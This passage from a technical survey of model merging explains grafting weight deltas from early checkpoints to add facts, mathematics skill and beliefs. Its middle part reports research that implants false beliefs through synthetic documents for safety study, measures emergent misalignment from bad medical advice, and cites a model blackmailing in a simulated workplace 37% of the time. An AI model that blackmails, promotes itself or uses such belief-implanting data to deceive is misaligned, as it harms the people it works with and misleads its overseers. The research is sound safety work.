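If the early checkpoint is the base model, this is ordinary task arithmetic with two deltas, one containing the new facts and the other containing everything the finished model learned after pretraining. With $\lambda = 1$ and no mask, both are added at full strength, as in the chat vector method, so any missing facts must have been lost to interference or a failure of linearity.

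Wu and colleagues explain the choice of an early checkpoint with a toy model. It has two parts, one for an old skill and one for the new task, and a gate that decides how much of each input goes to which part. If the gate sends a share $\varepsilon$ of the new task's data through the old skill's part, the training signals that the two parts receive are in the ratio

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

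As an invented example, if a base model has $\varepsilon = 0.1$, training it changes the old part one ninth as strongly as the new part. If later training on the old skill has raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.4, the ratio is two thirds. The toy model assumes, based on earlier research, that later training raises $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't prove the point. But Wu and colleagues also measured real deltas. For both facts and mathematics, deltas learned on the base model changed the finished model's most sensitive weights less than direct fine-tuning did.

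The mask relies on the Fisher information $F_j$, which measures how sharply the finished model's output probabilities respond to a change in weight $j$. For a small delta with entries $\Delta_j$, and ignoring interactions between weights, the change in the model's outputs on old tasks is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j F_j\,\Delta_j^2$$

The simplest mask sets the delta to zero for the weights where $F_j\Delta_j^2$ is largest. A more refined version uses an approximation called KFAC to do the same for combinations of weights within a layer. A small mask can be enough because the most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for nearly three quarters of the disturbance.

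### 1,125 invented facts

To make sure the facts were new, Wu and colleagues invented 200 entities and 1,125 facts about them. They wrote a question and answer for each fact in eight wordings, which gave 9,000 training examples. They also added 1,533 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The early checkpoint was the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and the finished model was its reasoning version. Before training, neither could answer more than about 0.1% of the questions. The test used new wordings and counted only exact matches as correct.

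With a KFAC mask that removed 0.1% of the directions in the delta, the merged model recalled 99.5% of the facts. Its parent can't have scored above 100%, so the merged model retained at least about 99.5% of the parent's recall. The merged model averaged 39.0% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and Wu and colleagues report that grafting kept mathematics performance at or above the finished model's original level. The simpler mask had to remove 1% of the weights to match this result. Fine-tuning the finished model directly taught it the facts equally well but made it worse at mathematics.

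Lowering the merge coefficient also makes a delta less disruptive, but it weakens the facts, even when the merge includes no second set of facts. Wu and colleagues got worse combinations of recall and mathematics by scaling the delta down without a mask than by using the mask. The facts evidently didn't depend much on the few directions that the mask removed, so protecting mathematics didn't require weakening the facts.

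Fisher merging, an older method that uses the same sensitivity measure, added none of the facts. It takes a weighted average of two models, weight by weight, so the new delta's coefficient for weight $j$ is

$$\lambda_j = \frac{F_j^{\text{new}}}{F_j^{\text{new}} + F_j^{\text{old}}}$$

Wu and colleagues found that the old tasks' values were usually much larger than those for the facts. If they are 99 times as large, for example, the delta is added at 1% of its strength. Fisher merging therefore shrinks the delta almost everywhere to protect the old skills, whereas the mask leaves most of it unchanged.

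The recall figure is impressive, but it comes from one small model and one set of facts. The training data also worded each fact in eight ways, which is more variety than most manuals contain. The mathematics result needs more caution, because the worked solutions in the training data may have helped the model retain its mathematics skills. They can't fully explain the result, because direct fine-tuning used the same mixture and still caused forgetting. Wu and colleagues also estimated sensitivity from the model's answers to mathematics problems and then tested mathematics, so the mask may protect other abilities less well.

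### Hard mathematics by the same method

Wu and colleagues also used grafting to teach a skill. They collected competition problems that the finished Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 16 attempts, and trained the base model on 1,533 solutions written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They tested the merged model on 111 other problems of the same difficulty and on the three competition sets.

Grafting was the only method that clearly improved on the finished model in both tests. The grafted model also did better when given four or eight attempts per problem, which suggests that it had learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, rather than just becoming more consistent. In a variant where the small model itself generated the training solutions, and both methods used a tuned merge coefficient, grafting matched direct fine-tuning on the hard problems and beat it by about eight points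 on the competition sets. With Qwen3-8B, direct fine-tuning also worked fairly well once its delta was scaled down.

Mathematics depended less on the mask. Wu and colleagues call the mask optional and say it matters most for facts, where the training data differs most from the finished model's usual output. Scaling was more useful for mathematics, where a moderate coefficient could improve performance on both new and old problems. A general improvement in reasoning may work best at less than full strength, as refusals did in Morrison and colleagues' merges.

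Wu and colleagues compared starting points for a mathematics delta in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released many checkpoints. Checkpoints from before the end of pretraining worked better than the final base model, although the improvement wasn't steady, and each stage of training after the base model made a worse starting point. A delta from an earlier checkpoint should interfere less with later skills, but that checkpoint is also further from the finished model, so at some point adding the delta should stop working. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with facts.

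### False beliefs at full strength

The second study, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), tested larger models and used no mask. The researchers wanted to give models particular beliefs for safety research without the side effects of training a finished model. They trained LoRA adapters on artificial documents, such as news articles and company reports, that treated something false as true. They then added each adapter to the finished model at full strength.

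For five false claims and Qwen3-14B, the results were as follows. The last column averages tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and tool use.

| Model | Belief in the false claims | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 9.8 | 78.9 |
| Trained directly | 92.8 | 63.6 |
| Trained directly, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 |

The grafted model achieved 87% of the belief gain from direct training and lost less than one point of general ability, whereas direct training lost 15. The early-stopped model shows that grafting's weaker belief does not fully explain why it did less damage. It is encouraging that grafting worked without a mask, but these general tests are broader and mostly easier than competition mathematics, and an adapter confined to a few directions may do less damage than full fine-tuning.

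Direct training also distorted the model's knowledge of things the documents never mentioned. In a related experiment with Qwen3-14B, the finished model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. That probability rose to 53% after direct training on documents about other invented organisations, but only to 18% after grafting.

That experiment allows an unusually direct comparison between facts and dispositions. Its documents described AI models with one of four behaviours, such as promoting themselves or raising animal welfare unprompted, and mentioned invented entities along the way. A single delta could therefore teach the model both that those entities existed and that it should behave in a certain way. Averaged over the four behaviours, the scores were:

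| Model | Belief that the entities exist | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, finished | 25.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 95.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 98.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, finished | 38.5 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained directly | 94.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 97.8 | 42.5 |

Grafting gave both models slightly more belief in the entities than direct training did, but it achieved only 80% of direct training's gain in behaviour with Qwen and 32% with Llama. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the belief test only requires the model to judge whether something is real or fictional, while the behaviour has to show up in open-ended answers. Still, the result goes against the idea that dispositions always transfer more easily than facts. Further training on conversations, some of which showed the behaviour, nearly closed the gap for Llama.

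A more extreme example involved conversations that gave bad medical advice. Training a finished model on such data can make it also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nutter and colleagues found harmful answers in 15.0% of cases after direct training, but in 0.13% after grafting at full strength. At three times full strength, the rate was 15.8%. The grafted delta wasn't smaller than the directly trained one, so the tendency seems to have been in the delta but too weak to affect the finished model's answers.

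Dispositions don't always need this extra strength. When Nutter and colleagues added a delta trained on documents about good conduct to a finished 120-billion-parameter model, its rate of blackmail in a simulated workplace fell from 37% to 1.2%. In their tests, only deltas trained on conversations needed a higher strength, which suggests that the form of the training data matters more than whether it teaches a fact or a disposition. Wu and colleagues' invented facts were in question-and-answer form, so that form isn't always a problem either.

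Both groups added only one set of new material at a time, and Nutter and colleagues leave combining several adapters to future research. The grafting results therefore show that new facts can survive alongside the large delta that turned a base model into a finished one, but not that a second or tenth manual could be added the same way.

### Joining a manual to a question-answering skill

Recalling a fact is only useful if the model can also use it. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of the pump company's plan, though its own example was an oven manufacturer. The researchers trained one adapter on a document and another on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so that the merged model could answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. The base model was Llama-7B, which is very weak by today's standards. One document was a *Dungeons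 & Dragons* game manual of about 25,000 tokens, and the other was a biology chapter of about 8,000.

Their merging method, CAT, gives each adapter its own coefficient in every layer:

$$\Delta W^{l} = \alpha_1^{l} B_1A_1 + \alpha_2^{l} B_2A_2$$

It learns the coefficients $\alpha_1^l$ and $\alpha_2^l$ from a small sample of both training sets and leaves the adapters unchanged. Like Latent Merger, this goes slightly beyond merging in the strict sense. The learned coefficients work better than setting both to 0.5. They don't have to add up to 1, so part of the advantage may come from diluting the adapters less.

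On 50 questions about the game, CAT did better than most other merging methods and better than training one adapter on the manual and then on the instructions. It did worse than retrieving passages from the manual and putting them in the prompt. The instruction adapter alone scored higher than the manual adapter alone, even though it wasn't trained on the manual.

The manual adapter may have learned rules that it couldn't use in answers, because it was trained to continue the manual's text, not to answer questions. The instruction adapter may also have drawn on what Llama had already learned about a popular game. On the 45 biology questions, the instruction adapter scored 43% without the chapter, and training on both sources in turn raised this only to 54%, a difference of about five questions. Prabhakar and colleagues show that merging can make a document more useful, but their scores mix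 recall, prior knowledge and answering ability, so the results don't show how many of the document's facts survived.

The clearest success in the study combined two skills. On mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, Llama-7B scored 5.9%, a coding adapter 8.0% and a mathematics adapter 14.2%. The merged model scored 21.1%, because it could both work out the method and write a program to do the arithmetic. This success didn't extend to three adapters. When Prabhakar and colleagues merged three that had each learned the same task in a different prompt format, every merging method did worse than training on all three formats together.

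### Combining facts from two adapters

Some questions need facts from two sources. In the earlier example, one adapter has learned that the pump in building 3 is model A, and another has learned model A's valve pressure. A merged model could recall both facts when asked separately and still fail to give the valve pressure of the pump in building 3.

The key-value picture of memory explains why. The second adapter stores the pressure under "model A", but the question mentions only building 3. For a simplified one-layer network, *Position* proves that the sum of two such adapters responds with a mixture of the two stored answers, instead of using the first answer to look up the second. Changing the merge coefficients might happen to rank the right answer first for one question, but the network still wouldn't be doing the lookup. If the model first writes "model A", however, those words provide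 the cue for the second fact.

In the experiments, one adapter learned who each of 100 people was married to, and another learned where each spouse lived. The model was then asked where a person's spouse lived, in wordings that weren't in the training data, and told to reason step by step. In one version the people and places were real but the facts were false, so the model couldn't answer from its original training.

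The main results come from Arrow, which adjusts the weight of each adapter to suit the input. The table covers four of the six models and shows the percentage of two-step questions each answered correctly. The extra training examples were about invented people, so they revealed none of the answers.

| Extra training examples | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
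|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Two-step questions with direct answers, both adapters | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Two-step questions with worked answers, first adapter only | 9.8 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| Two-step questions with worked answers, second adapter only | 10.8 | 35.3 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| Two-step questions with worked answers, both adapters | 73.5 | 85.3 | 94.1 | 90.3 |

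Without extra examples, the models almost always failed. The high scores in the last row suggest that they failed mainly because they couldn't combine the facts. Each correct answer required one fact from each adapter, and the worked examples contained neither, so most of the facts must have been available once the model knew how to use them. The model had to learn to write down the intermediate step, and showing it two-step questions with direct answers didn't help.

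Joint training supports the same conclusion. On Qwen2.5-3B, with invented people and places, a single adapter trained on both sets of facts also scored 0% on the two-step questions, a failure that merging can't have caused.

Like the shared skills in earlier merges, the worked method was effective when both adapters had learned it and much weaker when only one had. The examples didn't have to match the test exactly. The four models in the table still scored between 43% and 92% with worked examples of other combinations, such as where a person's spouse studied or where a person's child lived.

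These results are less informative about permanent merging. Arrow can rely more on the first adapter while the model names the spouse and more on the second while it names the city, so neither set of facts has to survive at a fixed, reduced strength. *Position* also tested a uniform merge, which scored 0% with invented names on both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. But the merge formula averages the adapters' $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, the shortcut that leaves each adapter's update at a quarter of its strength. The score could therefore reflect lost facts or a failure to combine them. Wrong answers to Yang and colleagues' questions about pairs of documents don't distinguish between these failures either.

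Merged skills can also fail to combine. In another experiment, *Position* merged adapters trained on simple and slightly harder mathematics problems and tested them on an even harder type. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 68% of these problems without an adapter, 34% with the uniform merge and 27% with Arrow. The worked solutions in the training data used ordinary language, but this model normally uses code to help solve problems, so the adapters may have suppressed a better method.

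The pump company could test the two kinds of failure separately by asking the merged model which pump is in building 3, then at what pressure model A vents, and then the combined question. If the model gets the first two right and the third wrong, a larger merge coefficient probably won't help, but adding worked two-step examples about invented pumps to every adapter's training data might.
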